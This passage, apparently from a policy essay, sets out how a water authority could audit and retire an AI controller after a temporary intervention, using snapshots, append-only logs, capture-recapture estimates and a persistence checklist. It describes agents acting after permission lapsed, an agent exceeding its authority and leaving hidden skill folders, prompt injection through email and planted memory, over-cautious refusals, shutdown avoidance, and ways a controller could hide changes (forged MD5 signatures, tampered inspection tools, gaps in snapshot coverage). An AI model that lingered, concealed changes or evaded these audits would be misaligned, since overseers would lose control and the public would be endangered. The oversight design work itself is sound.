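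Unlike the separate entries, a joint assessment would show that the controller had written the dosing program, calibrated the sensors the program relies on, and kept the job of watching those sensors for faults. A calibration mistake would make all three wrong in the same direction. The approvers could still permit all three changes, but they should then require staff to keep testing the water by hand.

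The FDA also has a rule about baselines. To sell a device in the United States through the 510(k) route, a manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device came with a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its own device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan, so those changes do not shift the baseline for the next approval. A water authority that invited a controller several times could likewise keep a record of the system's state before the first intervention, to see how much a series of small approved changes had altered the system.

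The model has gaps when applied to a controller. A manufacturer normally remains responsible for its device and keeps improving it, so the plan does not need to name an owner after exit or include a test of dependence. Most manufacturers also did not use such plans, according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues on AI-enabled devices between 2023 and 2025, reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. This is possibly because specifying changes and tests in advance is a lot of work. If so, an authority with a failing plant is unlikely to do it well from scratch and would need a template ready before the failure.

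### The European rule on predetermined changes

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, which is a check against the law's requirements, for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. Under *Article 43*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act site, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, changes to the system or its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, on the same site, adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that point.

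The rule on predetermined changes, in the fourth paragraph of Article 43, is still current. The European Union's 2026 amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, replaced only the article's third paragraph. The high-risk requirements will not apply until late 2027 or 2028, so nobody has yet seen how providers will use the exception.

CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, because its breadth affects who must carry out new assessments later. A controller that wrote its own list could similarly list in advance every change it might want to keep. The European procedure offers limited protection against this, because for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, the provider conducts the assessment itself, without an outside body. Someone other than the controller therefore has to sign the list.

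Even an honest, narrow list of permitted changes can miss effects elsewhere. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a later one uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer data, following a plan it declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. The alarm system may still perform worse, because its makers tested it with the old estimates.

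People and systems also depend on a water plant. A dialysis clinic may have set up its filters for the plant's old chlorine level, so the new dosing program could cause trouble there even within its permitted range. The authority can allow for this by recording, beside each item to be changed, who and what relies on it, and by warning those parties before day 1.

CERRE also points out that the European rules rely on comparison with an assessed baseline, which general-purpose AI systems usually lack because nobody has assessed them for a specific use. Similarly, the design of a controller with wide powers does not indicate which changes at a water plant belong to its task, so its purpose has to come from the invitation.

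### Three ways to draft the list

The approvers could write an exhaustive list of the changes that may last, a purpose clause such as "whatever is needed to restore safe water", or a list of prohibitions. The three differ most when something unforeseen happens. Suppose that on day 9 the controller makes two changes nobody anticipated. It replaces a cracked nozzle in the dosing equipment with an identical new one. It also decides that the chemical supplier is unreliable and commits the authority to a five-year contract with another firm.

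Under an exhaustive list, neither change may last unless the approvers add it. This blocks the contract, but an inspector who applied the list literally would also have the cracked nozzle put back. The list's errors are mainly exclusions of useful changes, which are fairly easy to notice because someone wants to keep the change and can ask for it.

The purpose clause covers the nozzle without further paperwork. It may also cover the contract, since a plant needs chemicals to make water safe, but it is much less clear that the plant needs them from one firm for five years. The clause could even justify an administrator account, on the argument that the controller would need it if the fault returned. Somebody has to settle these questions at exit, when the controller knows the plant better than anyone who might disagree with it. A clause this broad also gives an inspector no final form, owner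 or expiry date to check, and a controller could exploit that.

A list of prohibitions permits every lasting change it doesn't mention. The nozzle stays, and so does the contract unless the drafters happened to think of contracts. Designers in side-effects research had the same difficulty, because they could not list every object, such as a vase, that a system should avoid breaking.

The exhaustive list is the best basis because if someone forgets to list a change, the AI asks for permission instead of making a permanent change that goes unnoticed. The list becomes less rigid if some entries cover a class of changes whose final form people can check, such as "replacement of damaged dosing parts with parts of the same type", which would have covered the nozzle but not the contract.

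The other two methods are still useful within it. A purpose can narrow each entry, much as under Recital 128 a system counts as new and needs a new assessment when its intended purpose changes. A few prohibitions can limit what anyone may add later. For example, the water authority might prohibit administrator access for the controller after exit, deleting logs, and any change that only the controller can reverse.

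### Unlisted changes and emergencies

The controller will have to make some changes that are not on the list. The list governs only which changes may remain, and by default an unlisted change may not. For example, the controller may open a bypass valve on day 5 if the invitation gives it the power to do so, as long as it closes the valve before exit.

That default should not require staff to remove every unlisted change immediately. If an unlisted valve is holding back untreated water on day 30, removing it then would be reckless. The authority could therefore end any unlisted access for the controller at exit, but leave other unlisted changes in place if removing them might endanger people. Staff would control those changes and mark them as unapproved until the approvers decide on them by a fixed date. If the plant can't run safely without the controller on day 30, the approvers can openly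 extend the invitation and set a new end date.

NIST's guidance has a similar default for computer systems. Johnson and colleagues recommend that an organisation test a secure configuration, record it with any justified deviations, and approve it as the baseline for controlling all later changes. Anyone who wants a change submits a request, which staff record and check to see whether the change is exempt or already approved. If it is neither, they analyse its effect on security, test it and seek approval. After making the change, they verify it and close the request. Pre-approved changes skip the analysis and the decision, but staff may still have to update their records. Entries on the list of permitted changes would work like these pre-approved changes, with an inspection at exit to confirm that each result matches its entry.

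Johnson and colleagues warn that without access restrictions, nothing prevents people from making changes outside the process. The authority should therefore back its list with technical limits, such as giving the controller a login that can't create other logins. CSF Tools' *CM-3*, which reproduces part of NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security measures, includes automatic responses to unauthorised baseline changes and lets the organisation choose them. Automatic removal would suit a new administrator account, but an alarm would be safer for a pump setting during an emergency.

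Emergencies may leave no time for requests and tests. Johnson and colleagues recommend that the procedure include instructions for such cases and that the responsible board review each emergency change as soon as is practical. They also want at least one authorised person independent of the requestor to vet changes. These principles can be adapted to a controller, but the details that follow are a new proposal.

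Suppose a storm floods the dosing control room on day 16. To keep the water safe, the controller immediately moves the dosing program to a hired control unit that no entry covers. It records what it changed, why, and how to reverse the change in a log that the staff hold, and it informs the authority's duty officer within an hour. The duty officer decides whether the situation counts as an emergency. If it does, the change gets a temporary entry with all seven fields, valid for 72 hours. Within that time, the approvers can renew the entry, convert it into an ordinary one or refuse it. If they do nothing, the entry lapses, and the change is again unlisted and not permitted to last.

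The one-hour and 72-hour limits are examples. The essential rules are that no change becomes permanent just because nobody responded and that the prohibitions remain in force throughout, since people under pressure may grant broad access and forget about it later. The drawback is that approvers must make decisions when they are busiest, and a stream of temporary entries could lead them to approve everything unread. Grouping related changes into one entry would help. A large number of temporary entries suggests either that the approvers drafted the original list badly or that the controller is going beyond its task.

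### A six-week mandate with a planned handover

A fictional example from the Civic AI project shows a mandate's limits and how it ends. The project, hosted by the University of Oxford, aims to bring the ethics of care into the design and governance of AI, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*. The project's contributors include Ambassador Audrey Tang and Caroline Green, the institute's director of research.

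In Tang and Green's story, an AI system called the River-Steward helps a community after a flood. Its licence limits it to six weeks of flood relief, and its data expire after 90 days unless the people concerned agree to a transfer. When a housing problem extends across a border, the River-Steward passes it to a regional system, with a record of local consent. In the sixth week it hands its records and models to the housing office's permanent AI system, as its contract requires. The switch-off is logged, the ledger is archived, and the maps and tests are made public so that the next relief effort can start on day one instead of day ten.

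The lasting changes in the story have different terms. The data retention limit is more than twice as long as the mandate, so some data will outlast the system that collected them, and another person or system will have to delete them. Tang and Green would have the infrastructure enforce such limits automatically. The public maps have no expiry date, and nobody can reliably withdraw them once people have made copies. A list of permitted changes would therefore show "none" in the maps' reversal field, which is a reason to check them for private information before release.

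The handover ends the River-Steward's role but not the community's reliance on AI, because another AI system takes over the work, as Tang and Green intend. In their scheme, each system has an end date, but the duty to provide the service continues. A successor may inherit institutional records but never the histories of individual people's interactions. This is sensible for a permanent service such as housing. For the water authority, the last field of an entry should also cover successors, because a dosing program that needs another advanced AI system would leave the staff as dependent as one that needs the original controller.

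Tang and Green also propose a non-expansion pact that bars any system from widening its scope without fresh authority and local consent. They recognise that a system can gather power while staying within its mandate, so they want outside infrastructure to verify its limits and independent auditors to check its resources, instead of relying on its own reports. The answers in the last field also need independent checks, because the controller may have supplied them.

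They recommend practising a handover twice a year. The water authority has only 30 days, but it could hold one exercise on day 20 by disconnecting the controller for one shift. The staff would try, by themselves, to run the dosing program, recalibrate a sensor and shut off the link. If the dosing failed, the "No" in the first column of the table would be wrong, and the authority would have ten days left to correct the program or withdraw the permission.

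## Finding out what the controller changed

At exit, the water authority needs to compare the list of permitted changes with a list of the changes the controller actually made. It can't rely on the controller alone for the second list, because the controller would leave out changes it was trying to preserve if it were dishonest, and could overlook side effects of its work even if it were honest.

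An inventory that doesn't depend on the controller's word takes five steps. Before the controller enters, someone else takes a snapshot, which is a record of the plant's state at one moment. During the intervention, the controller records every change in a log that it can add to but can't edit. When the controller leaves, someone else takes a second snapshot and compares it with the first. Finally, the inspectors decide for each difference whether the controller caused it. The sequence is new, but most of its parts come from computer security, where administrators have long had to work out what an intruder left behind.

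### The two snapshots

Tripwire, first released in 1992, is an early and widely used program for comparing a computer's files at two points in time. Kim and Spafford (1993) explain in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* that they wrote it after repeated Internet break-ins, when administrators struggled to find all the "backdoors" intruders had left.

An administrator gives Tripwire a list of files to watch and, for each, the attributes that may change without a report. The program stores details such as each file's owner, size and permissions, and a signature, a fixed-length value calculated from the file's whole contents. On a later run, it checks the files again and reports which are new, missing or different. A signature takes up far less space than a copy of the file, but it shows only that the file changed, not how, so a rollback also needs a full copy.

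Signatures also have to be hard to forge. Kim and Spafford report that an ordinary workstation of the time took 0.42 seconds to find an altered file with the same length and 16-bit signature as a login program. For a 128-bit signature, 130 workstations searched for several weeks without finding a match. MD5, one of Tripwire's two default functions, has since proved weak, because anyone who writes both versions of a file can now give them the same signature. A controller writes many of the files itself, so it could show inspectors a harmless dosing program and later swap in a harmful one with the same MD5 signature. There is no publicly known way to do this with a newer function such as SHA-256.

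The first snapshot is only useful if the controller hasn't changed anything yet. Kim and Spafford (1994), in *Experiences with Tripwire*, recommend starting from a clean installation, but they found that administrators typically chose a machine they merely believed to be clean. At one site, the "safe baseline" turned out to be the first machine the intruders had attacked. A water authority would make the same mistake if it let the controller examine the plant for two days before taking the snapshot. Whatever the controller altered in those two days would look like part of the prior state. If staff have only a few hours in an emergency, they should start with accounts, permissions and control programs, where a small change can give lasting access.

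Anyone who can alter the stored snapshot can defeat the comparison, so Kim and Spafford advise keeping it on read-only media. Tripwire takes its list of harmless attributes from the stored baseline rather than the current settings, so an intruder can't escape notice by adding exceptions later.

At a water plant, the snapshot should cover computer files, valve positions, settings stored inside pumps and sensors, contracts, written procedures, and the authority's logins with outside firms. It should also include the number of staff who can dose by hand, because a fall in that number makes the plant more dependent on the controller.

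Inspectors should take the second snapshot immediately after exit, once the controller's passwords have stopped working, because otherwise the controller could make another change after they finish. Two snapshots still miss anything the controller changed and then reversed, such as an account it opened on day 8 and closed on day 11 after copying customer records. Kim and Spafford recommend running Tripwire regularly, for example every day. Daily snapshots of the computer systems would reveal that account and narrow each change down to a single day.

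### The log

Each entry in the controller's log should record what the controller changed, the earlier value, the time, and the approval it relied on. Staff keep the log on a machine where the controller can add entries but not alter or delete them. A common safeguard is to include in each new entry a signature of the previous one, so that removing an entry leaves a signature that doesn't match the entry before it.

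These measures protect existing entries, but they can't make the controller write an entry in the first place. The plant's own systems should therefore also record what each account does, and the controller should have accounts that nobody else uses.

In a TechInformed article about AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks), Claire Lebarz, chief technology officer of Malt, advises buyers to ask whether the log records every tool call with its arguments and the resulting change of state. This detail is useful because a log of commands alone would show that the controller ran a script called "update sensors", but not that the script also created a login. Lebarz adds that logs help people investigate incidents but don't prevent them.

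An agent's account of its actions is a poor substitute for a record of them. TechInformed describes a study of six leading models that found cases where a model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through tool calls.

### Who or what made each difference

A comparison can show that a file has changed, but not whether the change is cause for concern. Kim and Spafford note that most files are expected to change, as programs write to logs and people revise documents, and that a dangerous change is easier to miss in a long report of harmless ones. Tripwire reduces this problem by allowing exceptions. For instance, an administrator can set Tripwire to ignore growth in a log file but still give a warning if the file's owner changes.

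Exceptions don't help with changes to important files, where a colleague's update and an intruder's tampering can look alike. By early 1994, Kim and Spafford had reports of at least seven cases in which Tripwire alerted administrators to intruders, and dozens of stories from sites that used it to enforce their own rules. Some administrators found hundreds of altered programs, then learned that a colleague with full access had changed them without telling anyone. In another case, the cause was a failing disk.

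At the water plant, inspectors would first match each difference with the controller's log and the records of its accounts. They would then compare any unmatched differences with work orders, delivery notes, staff logins and weather records. Daily snapshots make this easier because, for each difference, the inspectors need to check only the people and systems active on one day.

A work order with a staff member's name on it may have started with a request from the controller. If a technician replaced a seal on day 14 at the controller's request, the controller caused that change. The inspectors therefore have to trace each work order back to whoever first asked for the work.

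Some differences may remain unexplained. The authority should attribute these to the controller until someone shows otherwise, since the opposite rule would give the controller a reason to keep poor records. But judging by the Tripwire stories, many of them will turn out to be changes that staff made and forgot to report. The authority should therefore investigate each unexplained difference rather than remove it automatically, which could undo a staff member's safety repair.

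Once the inspectors explain a legitimate difference, they need to add it to the stored record, or it will appear again in every later report. For several months, Kim and Spafford resisted making such updates easy because they feared that administrators would become careless about where they stored the database. Users later ranked updating among Tripwire's most important features. At the plant, staff should make these updates themselves and keep the original snapshot, because otherwise a mistaken update would erase the evidence of a change.

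### When the result looks right but nobody permitted it

Even a complete list of the controller's changes doesn't show which ones it had permission to make. A working pump setting looks the same whether the approval for it was valid or had lapsed the day before the change.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested how often AI agents can produce a correct result without valid permission. The agents were given 54 tasks: 18 in web browsers, 18 with other software tools, and 18 in which several agents worked together. Each task ran once undisturbed and four times with an event that removed the agent's permission before its change took effect, for 270 runs in total. In one task, the agent selected a payment method on a web page, and the page then redrew itself so that the selection pointed to something else. In another, an approval expired before the agent updated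 a ticket. The user's goal and the kind of change requested stayed the same throughout.

The agent reached the visible result in 262 of the 270 runs, but only 55 runs were authorised completions. All 54 undisturbed runs stayed authorised. In 207 of the 216 disturbed runs, the agent made the change without authorisation, and an inspector who looked only at the visible result would have passed all 207.

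These figures come from one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in a deliberately hard test, so they don't indicate how often agents exceed their permission in ordinary use. Before the model's final step, the software showed it the result of a validity check and let it choose only between committing the change and aborting. The check correctly flagged 215 of the 216 disturbed runs, but Qwen committed the change in 207 of those.

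Santos-Grueiro gave the same test to four other models, which did much better but were overcautious. GPT aborted all 54 harmless runs. In a separate study, the five models carried out tasks using simulated services. Partway through, the owner of a service changed the permission or its conditions and either sent the agent a notice or said nothing.

| Model | Committed despite the warning | Finished without permission after a silent change | Finished without permission after a notice |
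|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 207 of 215 | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma | 0 of 215 | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT | 4 of 215 | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Fable | 8 of 128 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Sonnet | 0 of 215 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. The models in the last three rows almost always respected a change in permissions when they were told about it, but usually finished the task without permission when they weren't. The changes they make in that case are unauthorised but not dishonest. If the approvers withdraw a permission on day 10 and forget to tell the controller, it may go ahead in good faith, and the inspectors will find nothing suspicious in the result.

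Ordinary quality tests don't reveal the problem either. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro had agents prepare software fixes and publish them. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system 12 times after their permission had ended, and every publication passed the software tests.

The record of permission therefore has to date from the moment when the change takes effect. Santos-Grueiro lists four conditions that must hold at that moment, and each could fail at the water plant:

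- The approval is still current. A 72-hour emergency entry may lapse before the controller finishes the work.
- Every step that had to come first is complete. The controller may install the dosing program before its three-day trial has ended.
- The approval names this exact object. Permission to recalibrate sensor 4 doesn't cover sensor 7.
- Nobody has cancelled the approval or replaced it with another.

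The order of events matters even when software makes these checks. In tests on three systems, Santos-Grueiro compared ways of stopping 12 unauthorised changes. Rechecking the target just before the change let nine through, partly because permission could still end between the check and the change. Checking all the evidence in the same operation as the change blocked all 12 and still allowed all 12 legitimate changes. But this protects only the routes that have such a check, so a controller with another way to reach the pumps could bypass it. A missing record is also not evidence that the controller had permission.

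Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, also object to judging agents by their final reply alone. They built a test environment where AI agents use real tools on inboxes, web pages and virtual bank accounts, and the effects of each step carry over to the next. Attackers try to misuse the agents, for example by hiding instructions in an email. The researchers examine the whole sequence of actions and any files and memories the agent altered. They score separately whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent noticed the attack, and whether it did the job.

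The three scores can differ. In tests of 12 models, Li and colleagues found that agents with safe outcomes frequently failed to recognise the attack. A snapshot at exit would show only the safe outcome, even though a slightly different attack might have succeeded. The most damaging attacks worked through stored state or long chains of steps. For instance, a false rule in an agent's memory may do nothing until a later task triggers it. If the water authority uses its own AI tools, the snapshots should include those tools' stored memories and instructions, because one sentence the controller left there could influence decisions long after exit.

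### Estimating what both records missed

The plant differs in 240 ways between the first and last days, and the comparison finds 220 of them. The inspectors trace 60 of those 220 to other people or ordinary events and 160 to the controller. The controller's log lists 170 changes that are still in place at exit, and 150 of those also appear in the comparison.

| | In the controller's log | Not in the log | Total |
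|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the comparison | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Missed by the comparison | 20 | Unknown | |
| Total | 170 | | |

The authority therefore knows of 150 + 20 + 10 = 180 changes. In this invented example, that is all of them, but the inspectors have no way to be sure. They can estimate the unknown number with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist marks some of the fish in a lake, releases them, and later sees what share of a new catch has marks. If n₁ is the number in the first catch, n₂ the number in the second and m the number in both, the estimated total is

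N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 170 × 160 / 150 ≈ 181

The comparison found 150 of the 170 logged changes, or about 88%. If it also found about 88% of the unlogged changes, the 10 it found imply a total of about 11, so roughly one change is missing from both records.

The estimate assumes that the two records are independent, meaning that a change's absence from the log doesn't affect the chance that the comparison will find it. Honest oversights might roughly satisfy this assumption. But a controller that wants to hide a change would leave it out of the log and also put it somewhere the snapshots don't cover. If it had hidden 15 more changes this way, the inspectors would still count 170, 160 and 150, and estimate 181 changes when the true total was 195.

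They can at least check how much the total depends on the assumption. If the comparison finds a share q of the unlogged changes, the total is 170 + 10/q, which is 181 when q is 88%, 190 when it is 50%, and 270 when it is 10%. If the controller may be hiding changes, 181 is therefore a minimum, and stopping the search after finding one more change would be a mistake.

Staff can measure q without relying on the controller by using error seeding, a method from software testing. They make, say, 20 harmless changes at random places around the plant and keep a private list of them. If the comparison finds 18, it probably catches about 90% of changes of that kind. The result is less informative about changes that the controller hid using knowledge of what the snapshots cover, so the authority should keep their exact coverage secret.

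The inspectors should examine the 10 unlogged changes first. The controller was required to log everything, so each of these changes indicates either a logging fault or an attempt at concealment. Some may be innocent, since installing a program can create files and accounts automatically. These changes will also take the longest to understand, because the log doesn't give their purpose or the earlier values. The inspectors should also check where the changes are. If several involve the same remote connection, they should search the rest of that connection by hand.

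Inspectors should confirm that each of the 20 changes found only in the log exists, and then ask why the comparison missed it. If most of them are settings inside pumps, the snapshots probably didn't cover the pumps properly, and the pumps may also contain unlogged changes. Inspectors should finish this check before they sort all 180 changes into those that may stay and those that may not.

### What no inspection can settle

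Even if the inspectors find every changed file, they may not know what a changed program will do. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever open a connection to the controller. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, but a real computer has so many possible states that checking them all is usually infeasible.

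*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) similarly proves that no test can always tell whether an AI agent that someone may have altered will ever violate corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it stays open to correction and shutdown by people. If such a test existed, we could take any program P and build an agent that does nothing until P finishes running, then commits a violation. Testing that agent would reveal whether P ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do.

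This rules out any single test that works for every agent, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Nayebi also shows that a randomised method can check an agent's safety in a reasonable time if the inspector asks only about a limited number of steps. The proof assumes a full description of the agent and its surroundings, which the authority would have for a small control program but probably not for a whole water plant.

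An expiry date can limit how much of a program's behavior inspectors have to check. If a dosing program makes one decision a minute and its approval lasts a year, they need to know only how it behaves over 525,600 decisions, which they can simulate. If 3,000 simulated years pass without a fault, they can be 95% confident that the chance of a fault in any one year is below about 0.1%, provided the simulation resembles the plant. But a program that misbehaves only after one exact sequence of sensor readings could pass every run.

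Another option is to permit only programs simple enough to check completely. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict AI agents in this way, but the restriction is realistic for a water pump. Suppose the program chooses one of 10 pump speeds based on the current speed and a chlorine reading rounded to 100 levels. There are 1,000 combinations of speed and reading, so staff can inspect the program's choice for each one. The approvers could add this restriction to the dosing program's entry before day 1, though the program would be less refined.

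All these checks rely on tools that the inspectors trust. Ken Thompson showed how that trust can fail in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run) that secretly added a back door to the login program. It also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself and inserted the same malicious code there. Its maker could then delete that code from the compiler's source, and each new version would still add the back door.

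A controller with wide access could alter the program that takes the snapshots so that it reported every file as unchanged. Tripwire reduces this risk by not relying on the computer's other utilities, which an intruder may have replaced. The authority can go further by reading the disks from a separate computer that the controller has never touched. Reading the disks doesn't check the small programs built into pumps, sensors and network equipment, and reports on those programs often come from the programs themselves. If staff can't find an independent way to read such a device, rebuilding or replacing it may be safer than inspecting it.

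## Telling permitted changes from leftovers that keep the controller in place

The inspectors have found 180 changes that the controller made, and they now have to decide which of them the list of permitted changes covers. They also need to know which of the others would leave the controller with a hold on the plant. Five questions, asked of every change in this order, settle most cases:

1. Is there a valid approval for this exact change?
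2. Does the change stay within the approved form?
3. Does its purpose still exist?
4. Does it let the controller see, decide or act without a new invitation?
5. Can the requester run without the controller while the change is in place?

The sequence is new, though several of its questions have precedents in work on AI agents. A "no" to any of the first three makes the change an unapproved leftover. The last two then separate incidental leftovers from illicit persistence. Inspectors should also ask these two questions about approved changes, because the approvers may not have realised how much influence they were granting.

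### Approval, form and purpose

A genuine, current approval doesn't cover a change if the controller has already used it up. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a task that allows the purchase of one item. Two purchasing agents working on it, each with a limit of one, can buy two items without either breaking its own limit. An agent that repeats an order after a timeout may also buy a second item, because the first order may have gone through. The water authority could likewise end up with two new chlorine pumps, each matching the same entry, which allowed only one. The inspectors should therefore count the changes under each entry as well as checking each change.

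Answering the second question often requires an instrument. The calibration entry allows a sensor to differ from hand samples by up to 0.05 milligrams per litre, so a sensor that is off by 0.08 fails even though the approvers permitted its calibration.

The third question identifies approvals that are still in force after the reason for them has ended. Suppose the approvers gave an ordinary three-month entry to the hired control unit that the controller brought in after the flood on day 16. If the staff have dried out and reopened the control room by day 25, the unit is no longer needed, even though its entry hasn't expired. Someone other than the controller should answer this question, because the controller could always use a purpose such as "early warning" to justify another year.

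### Continuing access is a new grant

In the fourth question, *see* means that the controller receives information from the plant, *decide* means that staff or software defer to its choices, and *act* means that it can change something there. A dosing program doesn't count merely because the controller wrote it. If the staff hold the code and can alter it, the program now carries out their decisions.

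An unapproved change that lets the controller do any of these things is illicit persistence. If the approvers permitted the change, as they did with the sensor link, the access is legitimate, but it rests on a new grant because the invitation's authority ended at exit. The new grant needs its own purpose, limits and end date for the same reasons the invitation did.

Work on AI agent security supports treating it this way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists task completion among the events that should end an agent's credentials, and recommends fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool. For example, an agent with permission to read a calendar can do much more if it later gains access to email, even though nobody has changed its code. Practice seems to lag behind these recommendations. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information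 between sessions, found almost no work on retiring an access token once the authority behind it lapses, and most of the research treats such tokens as settings.

The main objection to an end date is that some repairs need years of monitoring. New water chemistry can slowly loosen the deposits inside old pipes, and the trouble may not appear until long after a one-year link has shut off, so the authority might get no warning.

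But monitoring over many years requires a long record, which the staff can collect without the controller. If something looks wrong in the fourth year, the authority can invite the controller back for a day and show it all the readings. Live access is necessary only where a warning must arrive within minutes and nobody else can give it. In that case the approvers could grant five years of access, with a yearly review by someone who doesn't depend on the controller's advice. They should also arrange a reminder well before the access expires.

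This arrangement still takes effort, and busy approvers may renew the link each year without thinking. An open-ended grant wouldn't solve this, because nobody would have to review it at all. Tang and Green call systems that nobody turns off "zombie agents". They propose making shutdown the default and letting an agent run only if someone has recently vouched for it.

### Where a hold on the plant can sit

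To answer the fourth question, inspectors need to know where to look. A good starting list is the persistence category of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of computer intruders' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The category covers any access, action or change of settings that helps an intruder stay in a system through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. Its entries include new accounts, extra permissions, scheduled jobs, programs that start when a particular event occurs, and connections to outside services.

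The table applies these to the water plant. It also adds tool registrations, agent memory and staff habits, three places that matter when the visitor is an AI system and the hosts may use AI tools themselves.

| Place | What the inspectors might find |
|---|---|
| Accounts | An administrator login for the controller, or extra rights on a technician's login |
| Credentials | A password, key or token that still works after exit |
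| Scheduled jobs | A program that sends the plant's records out every month |
| Tool registrations | "Dose calculator" in the staff's AI assistant points to the controller's own version |
| Event subscriptions | Every low-chlorine alarm also goes to the controller |
| Agent memory | A note telling the assistant to prefer the controller's advice |
| Outside services | An authorisation at the chemical supplier that lets the controller place orders |
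| Staff habits | Operators call the controller before they change a dose |

MITRE's catalogue assumes an adversary, whereas the definition of illicit persistence doesn't depend on intent. Still, one useful entry in the catalogue describes how intruders sometimes secure a system after breaking in, to keep rivals out. A controller that closes a security hole at the plant is probably helping the staff, but the inspectors should check that it hasn't also blocked the staff's own access.

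Tool registrations and event subscriptions are easy to overlook because people tend to assume that an AI agent's session leaves nothing behind. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) describes how they persist. A tool stays attached to its name until someone removes it, a subscription keeps responding to its event until someone cancels it, and saved state can carry both into later sessions or to other agents. In Wang's example, one agent registers a tool for tidying data and sets it to write dates with the year first. A second agent uses the tool by name, expects the month first, and gets its analysis wrong, but an ordinary log shows only that the tool ran successfully.

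Wang planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in 20 language models from ten families and measured how often the models' answers reflected them. The rate ranged from 20% to 100% across models. In a separate test on two models, the planted material had no effect unless it was tied to a name, though Wang notes that this is partly by design, because the material was planted through the name.

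How long the effect lasted depended on what Wang had planted. Ten turns into a conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the preferences and instructions still shaped the answers in every run. A personal style of signing off had dropped from nine runs in ten to one in ten. The model didn't repeat the false facts even at the start, probably because it had learned the right answers in training, although two other models kept repeating them. Nothing a model learns in training contradicts "prefer this supplier", so the note in the assistant's memory is the kind of leftover that would last.

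The agents' finished work gives little sign of the persistent mechanisms. Across 6,000 runs, agents completed 74.7% of their tasks without the mechanisms and 74.4% or 74.6% with them. Standard logs captured 25% of the relevant state, and logs that also recorded registrations and subscriptions captured 75%, though these shares follow from what each log was set up to record. All of Wang's cases are artificial.

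*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a real case. An agent in everyday use had exceeded its authority and left an unwanted software package behind. In the first clean-up, an oversight agent removed the package, corrected the first agent and added a rule against such changes. Eighteen hours after the incident, the problem appeared resolved. Although the agent had acknowledged the new rule by the third day, a full review that day found 107 leftover folders of skills (instructions that an agent can load for particular tasks) and a damaged register that no longer listed the agent's 17 original skills.

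A scheduled job that does nothing during an inspection may still run later, so inspectors should look for the job itself and not only for its effects. In tests of coding agents, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that the agents' own commands for listing and stopping scheduled jobs were unreliable, and that one job stayed in place but didn't run while the agent was operating without its usual interface.

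### Measuring what the controller can still do

Checking changes one at a time can miss those that matter only together. The controller can't use an old password in a forgotten file without a way to connect, or an open connection without a password, so an inspector who considered them separately could class both as incidental. The authority therefore also needs to measure what the controller could do with everything it left behind.

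Attainable utility preservation comes closest to such a measure. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed it to penalize an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its task. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function Rᵢ. For each goal, the Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect, with later rewards discounted, if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. The penalty for the action is

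Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the Q-value for goal i. The penalty is then divided by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter, and multiplied by a weight λ before it reduces the agent's reward for its task.

The penalty uses absolute differences, so it counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind, since a switched-off agent can't pursue any goal, and an agent that avoids shutdown therefore keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. They tested seven agents in five small grid worlds, including one with an off switch like the one in Krakovna and colleagues' test. Only the full method got the best result in all five worlds. Penalties that counted only losses again let the agent disable the switch.

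The penalty's time horizon also matters. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250. Turner and colleagues solve this with inaction rollouts, the same remedy as for the vase dropped from a building.

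The authority can't use the penalty as it stands, because it scores single actions and compares each with doing nothing. The following version is a new construction that compares two states instead. For each of n test goals, pᵢ is the share of trials in which the controller achieves goal i, uninvited, in the plant as it is. The matching share in a copy of the plant with only the approved changes is qᵢ. The measure is

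Rise = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

Success rates replace Q-values because nobody can calculate the best possible strategy for a real water plant. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* sets a precedent, since it names the need for optimal Q-values as a limit of the original method and accepts any numerical score in their place. With four test goals, the results might be:

| Test goal, without an invitation | Actual state | Approved state |
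|---|---|---|
| Change the chlorine dose | 0.7 | 0 |
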